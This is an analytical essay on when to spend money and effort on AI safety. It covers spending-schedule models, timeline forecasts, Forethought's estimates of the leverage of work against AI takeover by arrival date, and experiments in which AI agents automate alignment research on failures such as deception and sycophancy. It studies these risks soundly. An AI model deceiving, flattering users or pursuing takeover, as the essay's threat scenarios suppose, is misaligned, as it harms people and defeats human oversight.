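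Following the best schedule instead of spending a constant 4% a year raises the discounted chance of success by at least 39% if success is moderately difficult and the median date is 2030, but by less than 2% if success is hard and the median is 2050.

Diminishing returns are the main reason not to save everything for a final burst. With the default exponent, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces 40 units of research, while spending $1 billion in one year produces 8. Doubling the saved money through investment would raise the burst's output only to 10 units. With an exponent of 3/4, which some economists use for crowded research, ten years of steady spending would produce only 1.8 times as much as the burst.

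The model doesn't represent serial depth, because no stage of research takes a minimum time. But it lets research become more or less expensive as knowledge accumulates, which Cook and Corlouer use as a stand-in for sequential and easily divided fields. In both cases, the funder should spend faster than when the cost stays constant. Cook and Corlouer found the sequential result surprising and left its explanation for later.

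### How reliable are the numbers?

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose the default values and said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer than that. Some were out of date within weeks. He and Corlouer assumed that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX, and that this wealth was growing by 20% a year. FTX went bankrupt the next month. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, the total would have been less than half as large and would have grown by about 6% a year since 2015.

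In the model, halving the starting capital lowers the discounted chance of success from 32% to 22%, and a poorer funder should generally spend a smaller share each year. Slower growth also lowers the best spending rate. But even with 5% growth, the best rate was higher than what funders were spending, so the advice to spend faster is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Cook later replaced most of the fixed inputs with ranges and drew values from them at random. The best constant rate was then only 4–6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% after. For a funder who doesn't know which row or column of the table applies to her, these rates are better guides than 35%, though Cook warned that he had used few samples.

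Trammell thought the approach was broadly right for someone who controls the whole safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to predict how other funders and AI companies will respond. If the others cut their safety spending by 80 cents for every extra dollar the funder spends, the total rises by only 20 cents. Cook replied that treating the community as one actor works well enough, since its members share a goal and their work probably doesn't change AI companies' behaviour much. This reply is more convincing about donors than about companies, because the funder's spending on influence is meant to change what companies do.

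Trammell also found errors that he thought made the numbers unreliable. One concerned the optional "fire alarm", a short period before AGI when the funder knows that it is about to arrive and can spend quickly. Research spending has an exponent of 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, so the better time to spend depends on the unit of money. Measured in millions, $100 million produces 100^0.3 ≈ 4.0 units of output before the alarm and 100^0.05 ≈ 1.3 after. Measured in billions, it produces 0.1^0.3 ≈ 0.5 before and 0.1^0.05 ≈ 0.9 after.

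Cook answered that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so this error doesn't affect them. The random-draw version also avoids the error because it uses the same exponent before and after an alarm. But the error affects the separate finding that a long alarm period would raise the chance of success by 56%. The effect of an alarm on earlier spending is also unclear. Including an alarm raised the best early spending rate in one set of results, yet Cook expected that leaving it out of the random-draw version would also raise that rate.

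### What is it worth to know the date?

If the best spending rate depends on when AI arrives, the model can estimate the value of better forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares a short forecast, with a median of 2027, to a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder who is nearly certain of the medium forecast raises her discounted chance of success by about 40% if she learns that the short one is right and changes her spending. In the reverse case, the gain is 20%. These gains are relative, so a 40% gain would turn a 10% chance of success into 14%.

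Changing one's mind by less than ten percentage points between the forecasts gains almost nothing, and even going from 40% to 60% confidence in one of them makes little difference. Across the full range of difficulties, people gain most from changing their minds when they are very confident in short timelines, wrong about them, and facing a hard problem. Cook was less confident in these results than in the original ones. He added that funders were already spending less than even the medium forecast justified, so spending more was right on either forecast.

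### When leftover money still has value

A simpler model gives much lower spending rates. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a community of donors chooses once a decade how much to spend on research, and can instantly turn any amount of money into research. If AGI turns out well, the donors can spend whatever they have left on other good things. They should spend at most about 3% of their capital a year if the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, and 5% a year in the first decade if the median is only ten years away.

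An earlier draft placed no value on leftover money, and its best plan spent a much larger share of the money each decade, and under some conditions all of it. Cook and Corlouer's funder also gains nothing from money left after AGI, which helps explain why she spends so fast. A donor who cares only about preventing catastrophe should therefore give more weight to Cook and Corlouer's spending rates, while a donor with good uses for money after AGI should lean towards the lower rates.

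Both models have versions about people instead of money. In Cook and Corlouer's version, a community has a stock of skills, staff and trust that grows by 40% a year at first and later by 20%. It can convert some of this stock into direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050, it should convert at most about 3% a year in the early years. For 2030, the figure is 5–10%.

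In the model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the community should also make its greatest effort after the single most likely year of AGI's arrival. One commenter found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it discredited the model. The result follows from the assumed growth in capacity. If capacity grows by 20% a year while the yearly chance of arrival falls by 10%, saving effort for another year still gains more than it loses. The result is only as credible as the assumption that this growth continues past the most likely year.

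In the labour version of the simpler model, people should only build capacity until 2050 if that is the median date and capacity grows by 20% a year. The model's designer wasn't sure this version was right. It also leaves out the recruits that direct work attracts, so a real field that followed the plan might not achieve 20% growth.

### Models that add AI labour

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* suggests, by its title, two ways to include research done by AI systems in the logarithmic formula. Suppose people do 1,000 years of work and AI systems do the equivalent of 99,000. If the two add up, the total is 100,000, and one more human year is worth b/100,000. If AI instead multiplies whatever people have done by 100, the total is the same, but only the first term of its logarithm, ln(1,000) + ln(100), depends on human work. One more human year is then worth b/1,000,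 which makes present work a hundred times as valuable as in the additive case.

The economist Li Gan has built two models of the period when AI is already speeding up AI research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. The period begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top experts at nearly all mental work, which takes 18 months at full speed. Using judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the company proceeds at full speed and devotes only 5% of its computing power to safety.

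Catastrophe can happen at any point in the period, and safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later point. In this model, a short pause in development is worthwhile when

m × A > w

where m is the knowledge gained per month, A is the total danger still ahead and w is the monthly danger of keeping the present AI running. Early in the period, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the present AI is fairly safe, so the pause is worth most. After about month 16, it does more harm than good.

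Learning later could still be better if stronger AI made safety research more productive or early knowledge became obsolete, which are two of Ord's reasons for waiting. Gan tests both by modeling a 12-month pause that moves research computing power to safety.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
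|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A substantial delay is best only when both conditions hold, and even then it adds just three percentage points. Obsolescence does more damage than bad timing, since losing half the knowledge subtracts about 16 points when the pause starts immediately.

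Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds a similar advantage for early work without a pause. If customers give up a fixed amount of service over the period, devoting a constant share of computing power to safety lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third of computing power on safety and reducing the share in steps lowers it to 51% for the same loss of service. The advice to put safety early relative to customer service would reverse only if the productivity of safety research rose by more than 5.5% a month.

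These results cover only the final months, and nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. They also assume that danger is present throughout the period. If safety mattered only on the last day, early knowledge would protect nothing before then, and rising productivity would favour waiting. Gan also assumes that safety learning depends on its share of computing power, not the amount. If learning grew with the square root of the amount, the part of early work's advantage that comes from growing computing power would disappear.

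In Gan's standard case, stronger AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold for the same computing power but doesn't speed up safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes a similar future, in which alignment needs new concepts and speeds up only after capabilities are far ahead. It also describes the reverse, in which AI solves major safety problems while a lack of computing power still holds back capabilities research. The case for humans doing safety research early is stronger in the first future.

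Cheap AI labour also gives funders a reason to save. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation about unfinished research, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that investments could grow 10 to 100 times and discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the explosion rather than before it. But under Cook and Corlouer's research exponent, 100 times as much money buys only four times as much research in a given year. Saving that much makes sense if AI labour largely removes those diminishing returns, or if the money has other good uses during or after the explosion.

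### Where the models agree

The two spending models treat leftover money and the conversion of money into research differently, but in both, a nearer arrival date justifies faster spending. In the labour versions of both models, a community that expects decades should put most of its early effort into growth. Both assume that growth continues at a good rate, so they have little bearing on a field near its ceiling.

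Other conclusions can change with a single input:

| Choice | What can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Aim extra work at early or late arrival | In the growth model, whether early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival |
| Spend about 5% of capital a year or much more | Whether money left after AGI has value |
| Do human research now or leave it to AI | Whether AI labour adds to human work or multiplies it |
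| Save money to buy AI labour | How steeply returns to spending diminish |

Cotton-Barratt thought that better estimates of such inputs could be valuable, and some inputs are easier to estimate than an arrival date. For example, a funder could test how steeply returns diminish by doubling the budgets of some research groups, keeping the budgets of similar groups the same, and asking reviewers two years later to compare the groups' work without knowing which budgets were doubled.

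## How should uncertainty about when AI arrives affect the choice?

Even with better estimates of returns, a funder would still need a probability for each possible arrival date, and forecasters disagree widely about these probabilities. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argued that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and look for plans that do well across that range, rather than debate whether timelines are short or long.

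Ord gave two reasons for a wide range. First, well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that few of the others see things more clearly. Second, individual forecasters are unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is known for short timelines. In the forecast Ord cites, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord thinks most people who hear "four years" understand it as three to five.

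### How much is a slow project worth?

Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and bring to enough readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to be in time. He used to think AI was too close for him to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

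The same reasoning works for any slow project. Let P be the chance that it pays off before AI arrives. If a fast project is almost sure to be in time, the slow one is better when

benefit of slow project / benefit of fast project > 1/P

The table applies this to the points that Ord has published from his own forecast, counting from 2026.

| Years until the project pays off | Chance that it is in time | How many times better it must be |
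|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 12 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 |

A project that delivers its benefits in 2038, Ord's median date for AI's arrival, keeps half its expected value, and some projects are more than twice as good as the alternative. A planner who looked only at the median might therefore reject worthwhile projects because they finish later. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be the better choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

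The two benefits have to be compared for the same amount of effort. Someone who spends five years on a book could instead complete five one-year projects, most of which would be done in time even if AI arrived in the fifth year. If the risk of arrival is the same each year and totals 20% over the five years, the book has to be about 5.5 times as good as a single one-year project to match the expected benefit of all five.

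Ord guesses that a person's best option, if it takes five to ten years to pay off, is still the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. Interpolating between his published figures gives a ten-year project roughly a 60% chance of paying off in time. The best option must therefore be 1.25 to 1.7 times as good as the next best, before any other adjustment. Ord says that best options are often several times better than second-best ones, which would make his guess reasonable or even cautious. However, he offers no data on how people's options compare, and the required factor rises quickly for anyone who expects AI sooner than he does.

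### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out Ord's extra multiplier for neglected work, which he thinks sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. The multiplier applies mainly if AI arrives early, so it favours fast projects. Suppose a fast project does 1 unit of good if AI comes late and 4 units if it comes early, while a slow project helps only if AI comes late. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the fast project does an expected 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 units of good. To match it, the slow project has to do 2 units if AI comes late, instead of the 1.25 it would need without the multiplier. With a 50% chance of early arrival, it has to do 5.

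Unfinished projects can also do some good. A doctoral student may publish useful papers before completing a thesis, whereas a treaty usually does little until countries sign it. If a project has an even chance of finishing before AI arrives, and would do 40% of its good if interrupted, its expected value is 70% of what it would be if it were certain to finish. To match the fast alternative, it would have to do about 1.4 times as much good when finished, rather than the twice as much it would need if unfinished work did no good.

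Some work remains useful after AI arrives, despite the disruption Ord expects. One of the long projects he suggested to Wiblin was designing institutions for a world with little work left for humans. Most of the benefit would come after the formula's end date. The deadline for such a project is when people settle on the new institutions, which could be years after AI makes them necessary.

The benefit of compounding research also depends on how much time remains after the project is finished. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 4, 8 or 20 years, and a training programme takes five years to set up and then adds 10 researcher-years every year. By the time AI arrives, the programme has added 0, 30 or 150 researcher-years, an average of 60. A planner who used only the median date of eight years would expect 30. Considering the full range of dates therefore favours compounding work more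 than using a single middle date does. This advantage is smaller in safety than in researcher-years, because an extra researcher makes less difference to a field that has had twenty years to grow.

### Greenblatt's case for short timelines

In a reply to Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with its apparent thesis but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. On those figures, a five-year project has to be twice as good as a fast one to be worth choosing, compared with 1.25 times as good on Ord's figures.

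Part of this difference arises because Ord and Greenblatt are forecasting different events. Ord is forecasting transformative AI, which might arrive after AI companies automate their research. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, considers full automation plausible in 2028 but notes that a shortage of computing power could then slow research. A company that replaced all its staff with AI might progress only twice as fast, or twenty times as fast. If transformative AI came three years after Greenblatt's event, Greenblatt's median for it would be about 2034, four years before Ord's.

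Which event to treat as the deadline depends on the project. A programme that trains human researchers loses much of its purpose once AI does the research, so Greenblatt's event is the better deadline. A treaty to limit dangerous AI could still help after that, so Ord's event may suit it better. One reader of Ord's essay pointed out that even his markers, such as mass unemployment and faster technological progress, could come at quite different times.

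Greenblatt's case doesn't rest only on dates. He also thinks that short timelines offer more leverage, meaning that the same effort does more good if AI does arrive early. Apart from neglectedness, he gave three reasons:

- Less will have changed by then, so people can design their work for the companies and AI systems that will matter.
- Early arrival is more dangerous, and he thinks most work does more good where the danger is greater.
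- People think more practically about events they expect soon.

The first, nearsightedness again, is the most convincing. The second can fail if the danger is so great that a little more work hardly improves the odds. Greenblatt said it depended on his views about risk and about which work is most useful.

He also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if timelines turn out to be long, more so than long-term work would be if they turn out to be short. This is plausible for many projects. A better way of monitoring today's AI agents could help whenever AI arrives, but a doctoral programme whose first students graduate in 2032 would do almost nothing to help in a crisis in 2029.

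In Ord's description of 2035, other companies may lead the field, perhaps using methods that don't exist yet, and China may make the best chips. High unemployment may have made voters much keener on regulation. In such a world, a monitoring method or good relations with the people who run AI companies now could become obsolete. Work for short timelines can also do lasting damage. Ord worries that people will compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge, or lose credibility by giving warnings that later seem wrong. Another reader objected that AI companies already use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing ahead.

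### Does preventing takeover matter equally at every date?

Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the work should perhaps aim at a better future rather than at survival, and that such work may have more leverage if AI comes late. He accepted neither claim, but was very uncertain. Forethought had examined this possibility two months earlier, in a January 2026 note on how much good people could do if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The note doesn't cover how likely each date is.

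The note separates two ways of improving the long-term future, each of which is the product of two factors:

value of work against takeover = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without takeover

value of work on the rest of the future = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

Preventing AI takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes control, so its benefit depends on how well people handle other problems. Similarly, better institutions achieve nothing if AI takes over.

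For work against takeover, the first factor is probably largest if AI arrives soon, because the risk is higher and fewer other people will have had time to reduce it. Forethought estimates that the second factor is largest around 2035. If AI comes in 2027, a sudden jump in its abilities makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By 2045, authoritarian countries are more likely to lead its development.

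In the appendix, two people each guessed the chance that humanity would avoid several such failures. By their estimates, a future without takeover is worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as it is if automation comes in 2027. A researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have more leverage in the 2027 case only if she could lower the risk there by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

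Forethought thinks that experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, since they would struggle to spend most of their money well so quickly. With more time, they could build new organisations, and slower progress might give them longer to pay for AI researchers that people can still control. Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years, and that direct work is best suited to the early part of that range and money to the later part.

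Work to improve the future beyond preventing AI takeover may be worth more if AI arrives later, because Forethought expects takeover to be less likely then. It is unclear whether people could also improve the future more in that case. They would understand the problems better, but might have less influence over AI projects run by governments. If they could improve it equally in both cases, and the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, the same work would be worth a third more with late arrival. Forethought therefore tentatively recommends focusing on timelines beyond 10 years for work such as preventing coups or improving public reasoning.

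Forethought's research note supports its method better than its estimates, which are very uncertain. Forethought calls the note rough, and its authors initially expected the future to be most valuable if AI came latest. They say they might have ranked the earliest date highest if they had made the estimates on another day. One set of figures also seems to contain an error. The four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, which lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75 but doesn't change the order of the dates.

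A researcher should also weigh her leverage in each case by how likely that case is. If she thinks the 2035 case is four times as likely as the 2027 case, she should aim at 2027 only if she could reduce the risk more than four times as much there. Even very high leverage on 2027, now little more than a year away, may not make it the best target.

### The latest forecasts

The latest published forecasts differ even more widely, partly because they describe different events. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a median of mid-2028 for AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly in August, and its forecasts now assume that only technical limits slow progress. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AI with the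 full range of human cognitive abilities in two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050, assuming arrival before 2100. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that their threshold was AI that outperforms top professionals at non-physical work for at most five times the human cost.

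Recent forecasting results are some evidence against the latest predicted dates for AI's arrival. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. But short-term accuracy is weak evidence about when AI will transform the world, and company leaders may have other reasons for naming early dates. Hassabis acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

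### What should the field, a funder and a researcher do?

A whole field can prepare for several dates at once. Suppose each extra percentage of work does the same amount of good however much people have already done, as in the logarithmic models. Suppose also that slow projects do nothing if AI comes early. The best share of the field to put on work for early arrival is then

share = E / ((E + L) × (1 − t)), up to a maximum of 100%

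E is the probability of early arrival multiplied by how much good a given percentage increase in work would do in that case. L is the same product for late arrival. The term t is the fraction of early-arrival work that is still useful if AI comes late.

| Chance of early arrival | Good done by extra work if AI comes early | Best share if nothing transfers | Best share if half transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
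| 20% | Same as if it comes late | 20% | 40% |
| 20% | Twice as much | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | Same as if it comes late | 50% | 100% |

Neglectedness needs no separate multiplier, because the formula already makes work more valuable where there is less of it. How much of the work's value transfers matters as much as when AI arrives. If half the value transfers, someone who gives early arrival even odds, as Greenblatt does, can reasonably want the entire field to work on it, while someone who gives it 20%, as Ord does, would want well under half the field to. Greenblatt based his claim about transfer on his impression of how such work turns out in practice. Researchers could test it by checking how much of the safety work designed for 2021's AI systems is still used.

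Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to early arrival, but suspects that the safety community may already be betting on it. He can't be sure because it is hard to see everything the community is working on. A survey of when researchers expect their projects to produce benefits would be cheap and would help settle the question.

A small funder should fund what the field lacks rather than copy the ideal mix in her own grants. If ideally 40% of the field would work on early arrival and 60% already does, her next grant should usually go to a project that pays off slowly, even if she thinks early arrival quite likely. Forethought lists outreach to students, AI safety research in China and support for politicians in junior offices as work that does more good on longer timelines, and detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques as work that does more on short ones. A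 funder large enough to change the field's overall mix should support both kinds.

An individual researcher can specialise in fast or slow work. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord advised people who are well placed to achieve something now to keep doing it. He thought people with a rare chance to build an institution or reach a senior position over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. A researcher's own abilities can also outweigh the field's needs. If the field would benefit 1.5 times as much from another person doing fast work, someone three times as good at slow work should still do slow work.

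Fear of regret can distort this choice. Suppose a researcher has a five-year project that would do three times as much good as the fast alternative, and an 80% chance of finishing it in time. The project is worth 2.4 times as much in expectation, but it also has a 20% chance of being overtaken by AI, which would make the years of work seem foolish. Ord argues that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

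## What should be done before AI systems do most of the research?

Deferral means leaving research for later, in particular for AI systems to do. The argument for it is that if these systems will soon supply far more research labour than people do now, work that they could easily repeat adds little when people do it today. For example, a slow project can finish in time and still prove unnecessary, because AI systems could have done the same work in its last few weeks.

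AI research labour is already cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) put the cost of an AI research agent at about $4 an hour, whereas they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the computers for their experiments, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

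Besides low cost, four conditions have to hold: AI systems can do the work, somebody assigns it to them, people can tell whether the result is right, and the work is finished before anyone needs it. The table gives invented probabilities for two kinds of work. Each probability assumes that the conditions to its left hold.

| Work to defer | AI can do it | Somebody assigns it | People can check it | It finishes in time | Chance that deferral works |
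|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model for 2,000 kinds of bad behaviour | 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 77% |
| Defining what counts as a hidden goal | 80% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 25% |

If people were sure to succeed at either task now, doing the tests early would add 23% of the tests' value, and finding the definition early would add 75% of the definition's value. People should therefore favour the definition unless it is much less valuable than the tests or takes much more effort.

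### Does human work add to AI work or multiply it?

Research done now is worth much more if it multiplies the value of later AI labour than if the two only add together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a multiplicative case in which people manage AI researchers, and the better they understand the subject, the more useful work they get from the same AI labour. The post suggests that each unit of human research today could then be worth ten times as much once AI does most of the work.

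Suppose that solving alignment takes the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years, and that people have done 500 of them when AI systems take over the research. If the AI systems then supply 5,000 a year, they need another 1.9 years. If people had done 50 more researcher-years beforehand, the AI systems would need about four fewer days.

- In the additive model, the extra work saves 50/5,000 of a year, or about four days.
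- In the multiplicative model, suppose the extra work also makes human direction 10% more effective. AI output rises to 5,500 researcher-years a year, and the solution arrives about 66 days sooner.

The second figure depends on how long AI systems need human direction. If direction matters only for the first three months, the saving falls from 66 days to 13. One reader of the post doubted that a shortage of human supervisors would hold research back for long. They would rather people worked on ways to use powerful AI systems without fully trusting them, since that would help with every research problem.

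Another reader found language models useful only on subjects they already almost understood. The models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one, and the reader needed that knowledge to recognise the wrong ones. This fits the multiplicative model and suggests that present research is valuable partly because it trains the people who will later supervise AI. The post's author hadn't intended that conclusion but thought both the training and the findings were significant.

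### Research with a score

The best evidence for deferral comes from problems where a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Alignment Researchers*, an early experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, its model Claude looked for ways to use weak AI models as teachers for stronger ones. In August, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests).

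Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and posted the result for the others to read. They continued until the scores stopped improving, for at most 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance. For each failure, they used three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the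 agents.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method outperformed the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

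Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and picking the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates their success. If all 150 methods truly closed 50% of the gap and random error typically shifted each score by 5 points, the best would appear to close about 63%. The results on the hidden benchmark are some evidence that the gains weren't just luck.

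The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Experts who could revise their work might have closed much of that difference.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human direction helped. They gave the agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. Both groups did about equally well. This is evidence against the multiplicative model for problems of this kind, at least for the choice of starting idea.

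However, people had already chosen the failures, assembled the benchmarks and set the rules, and all the agents could draw on years of published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from the sycophancy experiment, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They compared only one run with the review and one without, but the result suggests that earlier research made the agents about 1.4 times as effective.

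In another test, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The test covered only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that 60 hours of automated work could replace the company's whole alignment process.

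### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on questions that no benchmark can settle. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. Neither paper had been published, so the agents couldn't look up the findings.

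An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, computing power for experiments and full web access. Each paper's original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

People had to fix one fault in the surrounding software, but the agents did all the other engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

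The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats to their claims but did not change the design.

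The study covered only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which might do better.

Most of these failures were in choosing what to do, which people do in the multiplicative model. But nobody advised the agents on their research questions, so the study doesn't show that advice would have helped. To test this directly, researchers could give some agents an hour of expert advice a day, give others none, and compare their grades.

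AI companies also publish figures about their own research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that it has reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI also reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

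Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

Both companies' figures are self-reported and measure the amount of work AI does more than its quality. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI's headline figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what to defer. They support leaving engineering and well-measured problems to AI, but give much less reason to expect that AI will soon choose good research questions or recognise an adequate answer.

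### Making later work easier to automate

Erik Jenner, a safety researcher, worried that he was doing his experiments on neural networks too early, because future AI systems seemed likely to speed up much of the work and people might not need the results before then. He preferred research that is hard to automate but makes it possible to automate later research.

His example was defining a good explanation of a neural network. An explanation might count as good if researchers can scramble every part of the network that the explanation identifies as irrelevant without changing the network's behaviour. Finding a suitable definition may be hard for AI, but once people have one, AI systems can test a million candidate explanations against it.

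The August experiment supports Jenner's view. The agents could score their methods only because researchers had already built benchmarks such as HarmBench for jailbreaks and MASK for deception. They also needed several benchmarks for each failure, because methods that improved results on a single one didn't generalize well. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, which leaves agents with no score to improve.

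Jenner argued against stopping experimental work because the right concepts are hard to find without experiments, and because he didn't trust his own predictions about which research AI would automate first. He therefore thought the field's mix of projects perhaps shouldn't be extremely different from what it would be without automation. The Kirgis study supports his caution, since most of the collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

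### Handing over unfinished research

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that research can be worth doing even if people have no hope of finishing it. AI systems could continue an incomplete agenda, and without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. He mainly means agent foundations, the theory of how agents reason and make decisions. On this view, theoretical work that would take people decades may be worth starting even a year or two before AI systems take over the research.

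In a reply, Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that someone in charge has to choose to pursue the agenda. If the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI workforce probably won't continue it, and the earlier work may be wasted. He concluded that researchers should make their agendas credible and agree on how the work would reduce risk. He also recommended that they build the credentials and relationships needed to be hired to supervise AI researchers, and delay projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering is cheap.

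John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disagreed about who would decide. He argued that outside researchers could direct AI models in research because several companies sell access to models close to the best available. These researchers would need skill in using the models more than a company's approval. Other readers replied that companies control most of the computing power and may stop selling their best models. If progress accelerates, a model three months behind the best one could also be far less capable.

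Access has since become a practical problem. Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research, expects some of the most advanced models to stay unavailable to most people for long periods. It thinks AI companies may be unwilling or not free to share them with outside groups that lack strong security. A researcher who plans to hand over an agenda to AI systems therefore shouldn't count on having the best models, though weaker ones may be good enough for much of the work.

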